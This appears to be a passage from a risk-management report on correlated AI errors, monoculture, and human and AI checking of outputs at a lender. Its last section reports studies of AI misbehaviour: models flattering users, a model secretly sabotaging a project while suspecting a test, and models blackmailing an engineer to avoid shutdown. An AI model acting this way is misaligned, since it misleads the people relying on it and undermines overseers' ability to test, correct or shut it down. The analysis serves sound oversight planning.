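*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five agent systems, using 23 models and three programming languages, produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs then failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 if their failures had been independent. Using different languages didn't remove the problem. By Shape of Code's calculation, the programs in each language had about 425 joint failures, where independence predicted between 6 and 57.

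Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The lender could easily have the same problem. If its instructions don't specify whether "monthly income" includes an annual bonus, a second model will get the same unclear instruction as the first.

Products can also look different and still fail together. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that earlier studies of AI-written programs measured how much the code differed, which doesn't show whether the programs fail on the same inputs. It proposes measuring the two separately. A lender comparing vendors' products should likewise compare their mistakes, since different screens, prices and brand names show almost nothing about whether the products will fail together.

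### Whether different language models err alike

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared errors across more than 350 language models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on most correct answers.

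| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and design. A firm that buys the two best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

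On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. The lender could make a similar comparison when a vendor won't disclose its upstream model. If the mistakes of the vendor's product almost always match those of a known model, the two are probably related, though the match wouldn't prove it.

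Kim and colleagues also tested using one model to grade others. They treated the grading model's answers as correct and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. The grader overestimated models less accurate than itself because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. This overestimation was especially strong for models from the same company. The grader underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

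The hiring simulations used real résumés and job descriptions, and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have received none.

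A second simulation also limited the number of jobs by letting each firm hire only one person. Of the arrangements that used language models, firms got the best employees when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models were more likely to make the same mistakes than a random mix of models, but their greater accuracy mattered more than the lost diversity. Giving every firm the same randomly chosen model produced the worst hires.

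Better models don't necessarily fix shared errors. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial AI services from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022. In one test of spoken commands, three rival services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed together on 12.9% of recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors were independent. When a service improved, only about 10% of its newly correct answers were on items that both rivals had got wrong, although such items made up 27% of those it could have improved on. These services were older and more specialized than today's language models, so the exact figures may not apply to current products.

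### How many independent judges ten copies are worth

When several judges answer the same question, their correlation determines how much a second opinion adds. Suppose N judges have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. Averaging independent answers divides the variance, a measure of how widely the errors spread, by N. With correlated errors, the average has more variance:

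variance of the average = (variance of one judge / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

An average of n independent judges would have a variance of one judge's variance divided by n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Ten judges with a correlation (r) of 0.7 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.4.

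*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of about 0.70 among ten copies of a small language model. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true, and the market price combined their opinions. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2%. Markets with 5 to 40 copies did about equally well.

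Training explains part of this similarity. After a model has learned from text and example answers, developers often use preference training to make it give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%, so a firm wouldn't necessarily want to avoid preference training to get more varied answers.

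However, most of the models in these experiments had only 7 to 9 billion weights and were much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions focused on common misconceptions. The authors acknowledge that this may have increased the correlation. The same test might give a different figure for a large model that reads bank statements.

The formula also applies only to judgments on the same question. If the lender entered its 45 uses and their correlation of 0.09, the result would be about nine. This would not mean that the lender had nine independent uses, because outputs such as a complaint category and an income figure are not averaged together. The result would also not show the 1-in-200 chance of a month in which 27 uses fail.

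### The monoculture debate

In AI research, a monoculture is a situation in which many decisions depend on the same model or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop lets one disease destroy the whole harvest.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can be harmful even when the shared model is the most accurate one available. In its example, two firms each hire one person, and each can use either its own ranking of candidates or a more accurate shared one. If both use the shared ranking, the second firm hires the next candidate on the same list, even if that candidate is ranked too high. If it had used its own ranking, it might have caught the mistake. Under some conditions, each firm does best by choosing the shared ranking whatever the other does, but together they hire weaker candidates than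 if both had used their own.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues were more concerned about people whom every system fails (*Picking on the Same Person*, 2022). They divide the share of such people by the share expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if two systems each fail 5% of customers, the expected share is 0.25%. If the actual share is 1%, the ratio is 4. In their experiments, systems trained on the same records generally had higher ratios than systems trained on separate samples. The two groups' error rates were almost identical, so testing each system's accuracy separately would not have revealed the difference.

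Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, consider most objections to monoculture weak. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share a model. A monoculture changes who those ten are, but it doesn't clearly treat any social group worse. They also reject the objection that a monoculture gives people too little control over their prospects, because a shared model can still respond to new qualifications, and separate models may favour people who can afford to send more applications.

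They take two objections about information more seriously. Separate models can detect different strengths in candidates, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example. Using separate models may also mean that more options get tried. In a simulation with two options of unknown quality, people who shared all their information sometimes abandoned the better option after a few unlucky results, while separate groups were more likely to produce enough evidence to identify it. But a single system that combines several models can match or beat separate ones, if somebody pays to build it.

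Hedden and Raghavan also cite a result showing that when firms can choose freely between shared and independent rankings, the outcome is worth at least half as much as the best possible one, and often much more. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a bound for a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Raghavan, who co-wrote the original warning in 2021, now doubts much of the later criticism based on it.

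A separate dispute concerns the measurements, which can show correlated errors between unrelated models just because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose half of the lender's bank statements are clear and half are faint scans. Two unrelated models read every clear statement correctly and 60% of the faint ones, so each is 80% accurate. If their errors were independent across all statements, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. Instead, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the faint statements, which is 8% of the total.

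In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that most of the correlation in the Helm data disappeared, and some became slightly negative, once they adjusted for question difficulty. But they inferred difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so if every model in the data has the same weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. OpenAI's models, for example, seemed unrelated when analysed alone but similar once they added models from other companies. We therefore can't tell from the Helm data whether the correlation came from hard questions or shared weaknesses. In the more varied HuggingFace data, they found clusters that matched the models' origins better than the subjects the models were good at, and concluded that some monoculture exists there.

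For planning, the lender can mostly ignore why tools fail together. If three tools misread the same faint scan, the applicant gets the wrong income figure whether the tools share a weakness or the scan is hard to read. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs. The cause matters when the lender chooses a remedy. Using a different model may fix a weakness specific to the first one, but if the scan is hard to read, the lender should ask for a better copy.

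Cases that are hard for models can be easy for people. Toups and colleagues report that they had no trouble labelling pictures of facial expressions that all three commercial services had got wrong. A person might therefore catch errors that another model would miss.

### What applies to a single firm

Most of this research concerns many firms that judge the same people with similar models, whereas the lender is one firm that uses the same model for many different tasks. The findings about shared errors apply fairly directly when two tasks involve reading the same document, or when one model checks another. They don't show whether a model that misreads an income is also likely to misfile a complaint.

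The closest evidence on that comes from a second set of experiments by Bommasani and colleagues, who built systems for different tasks from one general model. For images, systems built on a shared model had fewer joint failures than systems trained separately from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. For both images and text, joint failures were more common when developers left the shared model's weights unchanged than when they retrained all the weights for each task. That is some reason for concern about the lender's 45 uses, which also leave the weights unchanged and differ mainly in their instructions and data. But the experiments used much smaller models and did not adapt them through written instructions.

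Hedden and Raghavan's most reassuring argument does not apply to most of the lender's work. A fixed number of jobs limits how many people a shared hiring model can exclude, but nothing similar limits how many complaints a faulty model can misfile. The argument fits loan decisions better. If the lender has a fixed amount to lend each year, a faulty score mostly changes who gets the money. Even then, the lender loses more if it lends to people who don't repay.

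In a hiring market, a company has a reason to avoid a model its competitors use, because it can profit by finding good candidates whom that model overlooks. A department at the lender has little reason to choose a less popular model for the sake of the whole firm. If each department picks the most accurate model for its own task, the lender may end up with 45 uses of the same model, much like the two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's example.

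Unlike a market, though, the lender has a central owner of the shared model who can consider the combined risk and move some uses elsewhere. A shared model also makes some problems easier to find and fix. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm. At the lender, switching back to an earlier version could repair dozens of uses at once if the fault is in the new version and the old one is still available.

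### What mixing models buys and costs

The lender could assign different models to different uses, which limits how many uses one fault can affect. Or it could run several models on the same input and compare their answers, which can catch individual errors.

Suppose the organization moves 22 of the 45 uses to a second model. Each model has a shared fault in 0.5% of months, and when that happens, each of that model's uses has a 60% chance of stopping.

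| Arrangement | Ten or more uses fail | Twenty or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 month in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Two models with unrelated faults | 1 in 104 | 1 in 9,000 |
| Two models, with a fifth of each one's faults striking both at once | 1 in 115 | 1 in 950 |

With two models, a month with at least ten failures becomes almost twice as likely, because either model can have a fault, but losing 20 or more uses at once becomes much rarer. The average number of failures stays the same, so the lender would be paying for a second model to avoid very large failures. This is worthwhile if staff can cope with 13 failed uses but not 27. The last row matters because the studies of shared errors give little reason to expect two leading models' faults to be completely unrelated.

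The main drawback of moving uses to a second model may be lower everyday accuracy. Suppose the second model makes mistakes on 2% of items and the first on 1%. If each of the 22 moved uses handles 2,000 items a month, the lender gets 440 extra errors every month to reduce the damage from an event it expects once every 17 years. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulations, too, accurate but similar models beat a more diverse mix. Moving uses makes more sense when the second model is almost as accurate, or when the lender also needs it as a fallback in case the first provider becomes unavailable.

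Running several models on the same input works best for tasks with a definite answer. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. Voting helped a lot, but the groups would have averaged fewer than one failure per million tests if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

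Begin and colleagues found a similar limit. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges if they are copies of one model, and about 2.2 if they are different models. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear loss of accuracy. The lender could try this without a second provider, although the result comes from small models. Making each copy's answers more random also reduced the correlation, but too much randomness made them less accurate.

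Asking the same model several times is cheaper still, but it helps only when the errors vary. If the income reader gets a statement wrong 30% of the time at random, three attempts will all be wrong only 2.7% of the time. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) proves a related result about training several models on the same data. Repeating the training can help when errors come from random choices made during training, but not when the data is missing something. For example, if one customer in 1,000 belongs to a particular group, there is a 5% chance that a random sample of 3,000 records contains nobody from it. Every model trained on that sample could then fail the same customers, and only more data would help.

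Comparing models also multiplies costs, and someone has to resolve differences between their outputs. Majority voting works for income figures but not for choosing the best of three credit memos. Each extra model also gives the lender more retesting to do.

For most of the 45 uses, the lender should probably keep the more accurate model and have a tested fallback. It could move four of its eight high-ranked uses to the second model, if that model performs nearly as well on them. At the earlier estimates of 30 working days to validate a model and ten for each use, this would take 70 days, compared with 250 to move 22 uses. A fault confined to one model could then stop no more than four of the eight.

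## Checking outputs with people and with other models

Even with careful testing, the lender's AI will produce some wrong outputs in everyday work, so the lender also has to decide who or what checks its outputs. People miss many AI errors, though, and a second model may make the same mistake as the first.

### Approval before use and monitoring with power to intervene

The OCC's framework for examiners describes two ways for people to oversee AI, according to Morrison Foerster. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, or an action before the system carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person actively monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

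An underwriter who approves each credit memo is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the missed-payments agent move customers' money is on the loop only if they can stop a transfer. If transfers clear within two seconds, the supervisor has the authority to intervene but too little time to do it, so the lender would have to hold each transfer for perhaps half an hour.

Under the framework, a bank may set the level of human involvement based on a use's possible consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. High volume can rule out human approval, because someone would have to read every output.

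### The time it takes to approve everything

The lender's ten high-ranked uses each make 5,000 decisions a month, and its 50 low-ranked uses each handle 2,000 items. Suppose an employee needs five minutes to check a high-ranked output against the file and two minutes to check any other. Five minutes is plausible for a short document. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a simulation in which clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

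high-ranked uses: 10 × 5,000 × 5 = 250,000 minutes a month

low-ranked uses: 50 × 2,000 × 2 = 200,000 minutes a month

The total is 7,500 hours. If a full-time reviewer can read for 130 hours a month, the lender needs 58 reviewers, or about one in seven employees at a firm of 400. Ten reviewers would have only 31 seconds per output, which is probably enough time to see that a memo looks normal, but not to compare it with the applicant's bank statements.

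Reading time also limits how much AI can speed up work. If a memo takes 60 minutes to write without AI, and an underwriter spends two minutes requesting a draft and 15 checking it, the work can go at most 3.5 times faster, even if every draft is perfect. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies the same reasoning to an OpenAI test of professional tasks and calculates that review time alone limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times.

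### How often people catch AI errors

The best controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in AI output and count how many get past reviewers. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

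Training does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, more than 12 minutes per case, so they were not especially rushed. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations were wrong in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat.

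The study closest to the lender's work tested about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not it was biased, so their disagreements did not single out the biased system. Changing the AI had more effect than relying on people to catch the bias. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), a version programmed for fairness reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

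Experience more clearly helps reviewers catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An expert underwriter may therefore be a better reviewer than a new one, but could still miss many errors.

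Explanations from the AI are a less dependable remedy for over-reliance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. So the lender might do better to show the underwriter the bank statement line that a figure came from, rather than a paragraph of reasoning.

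Human review can work very well. *For the record* cites evidence that it cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense in the sentence, so they may be easier to spot than a plausible wrong diagnosis.

### Approval rates at work

As with the memo tool earlier, a high approval rate can mean good drafts or inattentive reviewers, and the number of edits isn't enough to tell which. If 20 of 1,000 memos contain a serious error and an underwriter changes 20, the changed memos may not be the ones with the errors.

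Few public records show how people approve AI outputs at work, and not all of them show people accepting whatever the AI produces. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which added to the review work. The usage figure does not show whether staff caught errors in the drafts they sent.

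In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK family doctors, 41% of those using AI note-taking said they corrected nearly all their notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Since 44% found errors in 10% to 30% of notes, some of the doctors who rarely make corrections may be missing errors, or they may have better tools or simpler cases. People's own accounts of checking are weak evidence of how well they check. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), many of the 1,503 US respondents reported checking AI output, but a survey can't measure how many mistakes they found.

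Better AI can also make reviewers less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a recruiting study that called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, and with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

Lijo's mathematical model shows why this could happen even to a sensible reviewer. Checking is worthwhile when the share of drafts with an error is above a threshold:

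threshold = time to find an error / (cost of a missed error − cost of fixing it)

If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten minutes to fix it and 600 minutes to deal with it later, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. As drafts improve, a well-informed reviewer spends less time on each one, and about 0.85% of all drafts still contain an error after checking, until the error rate before checking falls below that level. An upgrade to the shared model might therefore save the underwriters time without reducing the number of bad memos.

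To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below the threshold, the lender would need to check about 350 drafts and find no errors. Guessing the rate is risky, especially if the guess is too low. In Lijo's example, when errors are common, a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value loses about 34 minutes per draft, including later consequences. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses about seven minutes.

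### Whether AI errors always pass into human judgment

Human oversight would be nearly useless if reviewers absorbed a model's mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether this happens on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between typical human forecasters, so consulting all three models was little better than consulting one.

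Spiro then looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but this could have been because the models were often right and forecasters move towards the truth as news arrives. After adjusting for movement towards the eventual outcome, Spiro found no statistically significant influence from the models.

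This is evidence against the claim that AI errors always spread to people, but only weak evidence that the errors don't spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and nobody recorded which forecasters had consulted AI. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models. A new underwriter who is worse than the tool at reading accounts has more reason to defer to it.

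Another of Spiro's results gives a reason to doubt that a person is an independent check on a model. Before ChatGPT's launch, people already tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models did, possibly because the models had learned from human writing. The comparison covers only five categories of question, so the pattern could be chance. If it is real, an underwriter and a model might misjudge the same applicant even though neither has influenced the other.

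### Why firms use a second model, and when it adds little

A second model can check all 150,000 of the lender's monthly outputs, which its staff cannot do. Suppose 600 outputs contain a harmful error, and the checking model flags 60% of those and 2.7% of the sound outputs. People then read only the flagged outputs.

genuine flags: 600 × 0.60 = 360

false alarms: 149,400 × 0.027 ≈ 4,034

Reading these 4,394 outputs at an average of three minutes each takes 220 hours, which would occupy fewer than two people instead of 58. But about 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, so reviewers may get used to dismissing them. The other 240 errors are not flagged.

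The 60% catch rate comes from *To Err Is Human* (2025), in which an AI checker found 54 of 90 mistakes that researchers had inserted into scientific papers. People examined 316 problems it had flagged in other papers and confirmed 83% as genuine. The lender should expect a much lower share of flagged problems to be genuine because its errors are rarer.

Several checkers can find more errors than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would also increase as a firm added checkers. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake.

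Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI that checks medical notes against transcripts of the consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, one sound and one flawed. Checkers scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of cases when it contained added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Similarly, a checker at the lender might notice an invented salary in a credit memo but miss the omission of two late payments.

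It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote did not solve the problem. One version of the list method flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of sound notes. But in a test on only 20 pairs with added or altered facts, checkers that worked from a list did worse than an ordinary checker. The lender would therefore need separate checks for missing and invented facts.

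*From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. That is true if the reviewer sees only the output, but a reviewer who also has the source can redo part of the work. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions.

The choice of checking model matters because models tend to approve answers like their own. Studies from 2024 had already found that models favour their own output. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether choosing a different model as the judge solves the problem. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

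similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Nine models judged answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and this held after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

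Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. In their analysis, harder questions explained little of this trend. The models are old by late-2026 standards, and the study shows only a correlation. But the result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a model overrates others that share its errors, so using a checker from a different provider is not enough.

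The errors an AI checker catches also depend on how its instructions describe the model that wrote the draft. In Lijo's experiment, an AI checker reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When Lijo understated the drafting model's error rate tenfold, the checker checked seven fewer figures per brief than it did when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The lender should therefore avoid instructions such as "this tool is highly accurate", and keep any error rate it includes up to date.

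### An appeal against a refused loan

An appeal gives a refused applicant a second decision, but its value depends heavily on whether the reviewer repeats the original mistake. In an illustrative case, the lender has wrongly refused 1,000 applicants, and all of them appeal.

independent reviewer who corrects 80%: 1,000 − 800 = 200 still refused

reviewer who shares the original error in 60% of cases and corrects 80% of the rest: 1,000 − (400 × 0.80) = 680 still refused

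Both reviewers correct 80% of the errors they can see, but the second leaves more than three times as many people wrongly refused. Even an independent reviewer who corrected only half of the errors would do better than the second, leaving 500 people wrongly refused.

The lender could send the 680 remaining cases to a person. If that person worked from the original documents and corrected 80% of the cases, 136 applicants would remain wrongly refused. If the person read the model's two refusals first and deferred to them half the time, the correction rate would fall to 40%, leaving 408 wrongly refused. The person should therefore reach a view from the documents before seeing the refusals.

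Most wrongly refused applicants may never appeal. If only 100 of the 1,000 appeal, even the independent reviewer helps 80 of them, and 920 applicants remain refused. The lender also needs to review a random sample of refusals.

### Choosing what to check and who checks it

Human checks help most where errors are concentrated and the evidence is easy to see. In the earlier test of the income reader on 1,000 applicants, nine of the 12 errors involved the 100 who were self-employed. Staff who checked only those 100 would see three-quarters of the errors for a tenth of the work. Human judgement is also particularly important in ambiguous lending cases, according to a case study by the German research institute HIIG. For example, a person can phone an applicant to ask about an unexplained payment.

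The lender should also sample outputs that nothing has flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar check on payment errors in SNAP, the US food-aid program. When AI caught only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if people reviewed only flagged cases, compared with 25 if people also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. Even in the combined approach, nobody looked again at a flagged case after a person had failed to correct it, so the sample should also include a few flagged cases that people have already reviewed.

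Plain rules are best when the lender can state the condition exactly. A program that blocks refunds over $40 doesn't share the language model's weaknesses and costs almost nothing to run. The checker needs to be a different model when it has to interpret the same document and can approve the output without human review, or when it decides an appeal. The same model may still be adequate for minor tasks, such as checking that a memo has all its headings. Using a different model also offers some protection if the first one is deliberately deceptive, which the next section covers.

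| Use | Main check | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading incomes | An ordinary program rereads standard statements | Check unusual layouts, self-employed applicants and disagreements |
| Drafting credit memos | A different model lists the facts in the file and looks for each in the memo | Make the decision, with the source documents alongside |
| Agent for missed payments | Fixed limits and a delay before transfers | Monitor the agent and stop suspicious transfers |
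| Sorting complaints | A different model rereads mail sorted as general enquiries | Read flagged messages and a random sample of the rest |
| Tidying meeting notes | None before use | Correct mistakes as they read |

A person needs to check the income on about 60 of the 300 daily applications because their layouts are unusual, and on any others where the two figures differ. At two minutes each, the 60 take two hours a day. This checks the income reader's figure before it enters the credit score, without requiring someone to approve all 300.

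### Measuring a reviewer's catch rate

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to add outputs with known errors, called seeded errors, to the normal queue and count how many the reviewer finds. The lender should tell staff that it does this, and must remove every seeded error before it can affect a customer. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues for testing human overseers in a similar way. In an experiment its writers ran, people did not learn to disregard poor AI advice, even after several rounds with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

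If reviewers find 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% range for their catch rate is about 50% to 70%. If they find 12 of 20, the range is about 39% to 78%, which is too wide for judging an individual employee. The lender should mostly use the results to compare working methods, such as reviewing with and without the source document. It should also record how often reviewers reject sound outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

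Seeded errors can be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to insert contradictions into scientific papers, and human raters judged that 34% of the contradictions they examined disrupted the flow of the text. Every AI review system in the study did worse on real mistakes than on inserted ones. The lender could reduce this problem by seeding errors from its own past work, including omissions.

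The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors get through. If reviewers corrected 30 real errors in a month and caught 60% of seeded ones, there were probably about 30 / 0.60 = 50 real errors, of which 20 reached the next step. If real errors are harder to find than seeded ones, and reviewers caught only 40% of them, there were 75 real errors and 45 got through.

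## Tracing how alignment faults in a shared model spread

A reviewer's catch rate shows how many errors get through, but not whether they share a bias. Suppose the lender's shared model tends to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Even if each of the 45 uses that depend on it had an acceptable error rate, the mistakes would still tend to favour whoever made the request. This flattery is an alignment fault because neither the provider nor the lender intended it.

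### How an alignment fault differs from an ordinary error

An ordinary error usually doesn't depend on who is asking. If the income reader misreads a faint scan, it will probably misread it for any employee who submits it, but a flattering model gives different answers to different people.

Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 3% chance of default, and underwriters ask the memo tool to estimate that chance. Half of the requests hint that the underwriter likes the applicant, and half hint at doubts. The tool answers 2% for the first group and 4% for the second. The average is still 3%, so validators who compare only the average with the actual default rate find nothing wrong, although every estimate is off by a third.

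Tests can also miss an alignment fault because they differ from everyday work. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models used ordinary chat without tools. This had been enough for earlier models that people mostly used for chat, but Claude 4 sometimes behaved badly in tests where it could take actions. A lender that tested only the office assistant's chat answers would therefore learn little about a payments agent that runs on the same model.

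In one test of Claude Sonnet 4, harmful behaviour was significantly more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Vendors often sell an upstream model under a different name, so the provider's test results may not hold for the vendor's product.

A model may also behave differently when the situation looks like a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, ran a scenario in which a model could secretly sabotage a project. In 12 of 20 runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether the suspicion had any effect.

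### Mild flattery in four workflows

Here is how a mild tendency to flatter might appear in four of the lender's workflows.

| Workflow | What the request hints | What the draft does | How the owner might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit memo | The loan officer wants the loan approved | Calls two late payments "isolated" | The loan officer's notes were too optimistic |
| Complaint summary | A manager is asking about their own team | Says that the customer disliked the tone, and omits that staff quoted the wrong fee | The tool missed a detail |
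| Staff appraisal | The manager likes the employee | Praises effort and barely mentions missed targets | Managers are often generous |
| Risk report to the board | The head of risk expects good news | Describes a breached limit as "broadly in line" | The wording was diplomatic |

Each explanation is reasonable, and no owner has a good way to rule it out alone. Suppose each owner finds 20 mistakes in a quarter and notes whether each one favoured the person who made the request. About ten would if the model didn't flatter, but mild flattery raises the number to 13. Chance alone would produce 13 or more about 13% of the time, so no owner has much reason to investigate. Across all four workflows, however, 52 of 80 mistakes favour the requester, and chance would produce that many or more only about once in 200 quarters.

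Nobody at the lender is likely to add these figures up. Appraisals are confidential, the complaints team doesn't see credit memos, and few incident forms have a field for whom a mistake would have pleased. The dependency graph shows that the four tools share a model, but it doesn't show that their mistakes have anything in common.

One workflow's output can also be another's input. Suppose the board discusses complaints whenever its risk report shows more than 50 serious ones in a month, and this month there are 60. The complaint tool describes 10% of them as minor, leaving 54. The tool that drafts the risk report then treats 10% of those as resolved, leaving about 49. The board therefore doesn't discuss the complaints, even though each tool correctly handled 90% of the serious complaints it received.

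This example is invented, but such a fault can pass a provider's tests and reach customers, as happened in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

### The same weights in every use

A fault spreads most directly when many applications call the same model. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, tested 16 models as agents in invented companies. Some models blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown, which suggests that a model can carry a harmful tendency into office work unrelated to how people normally test it.

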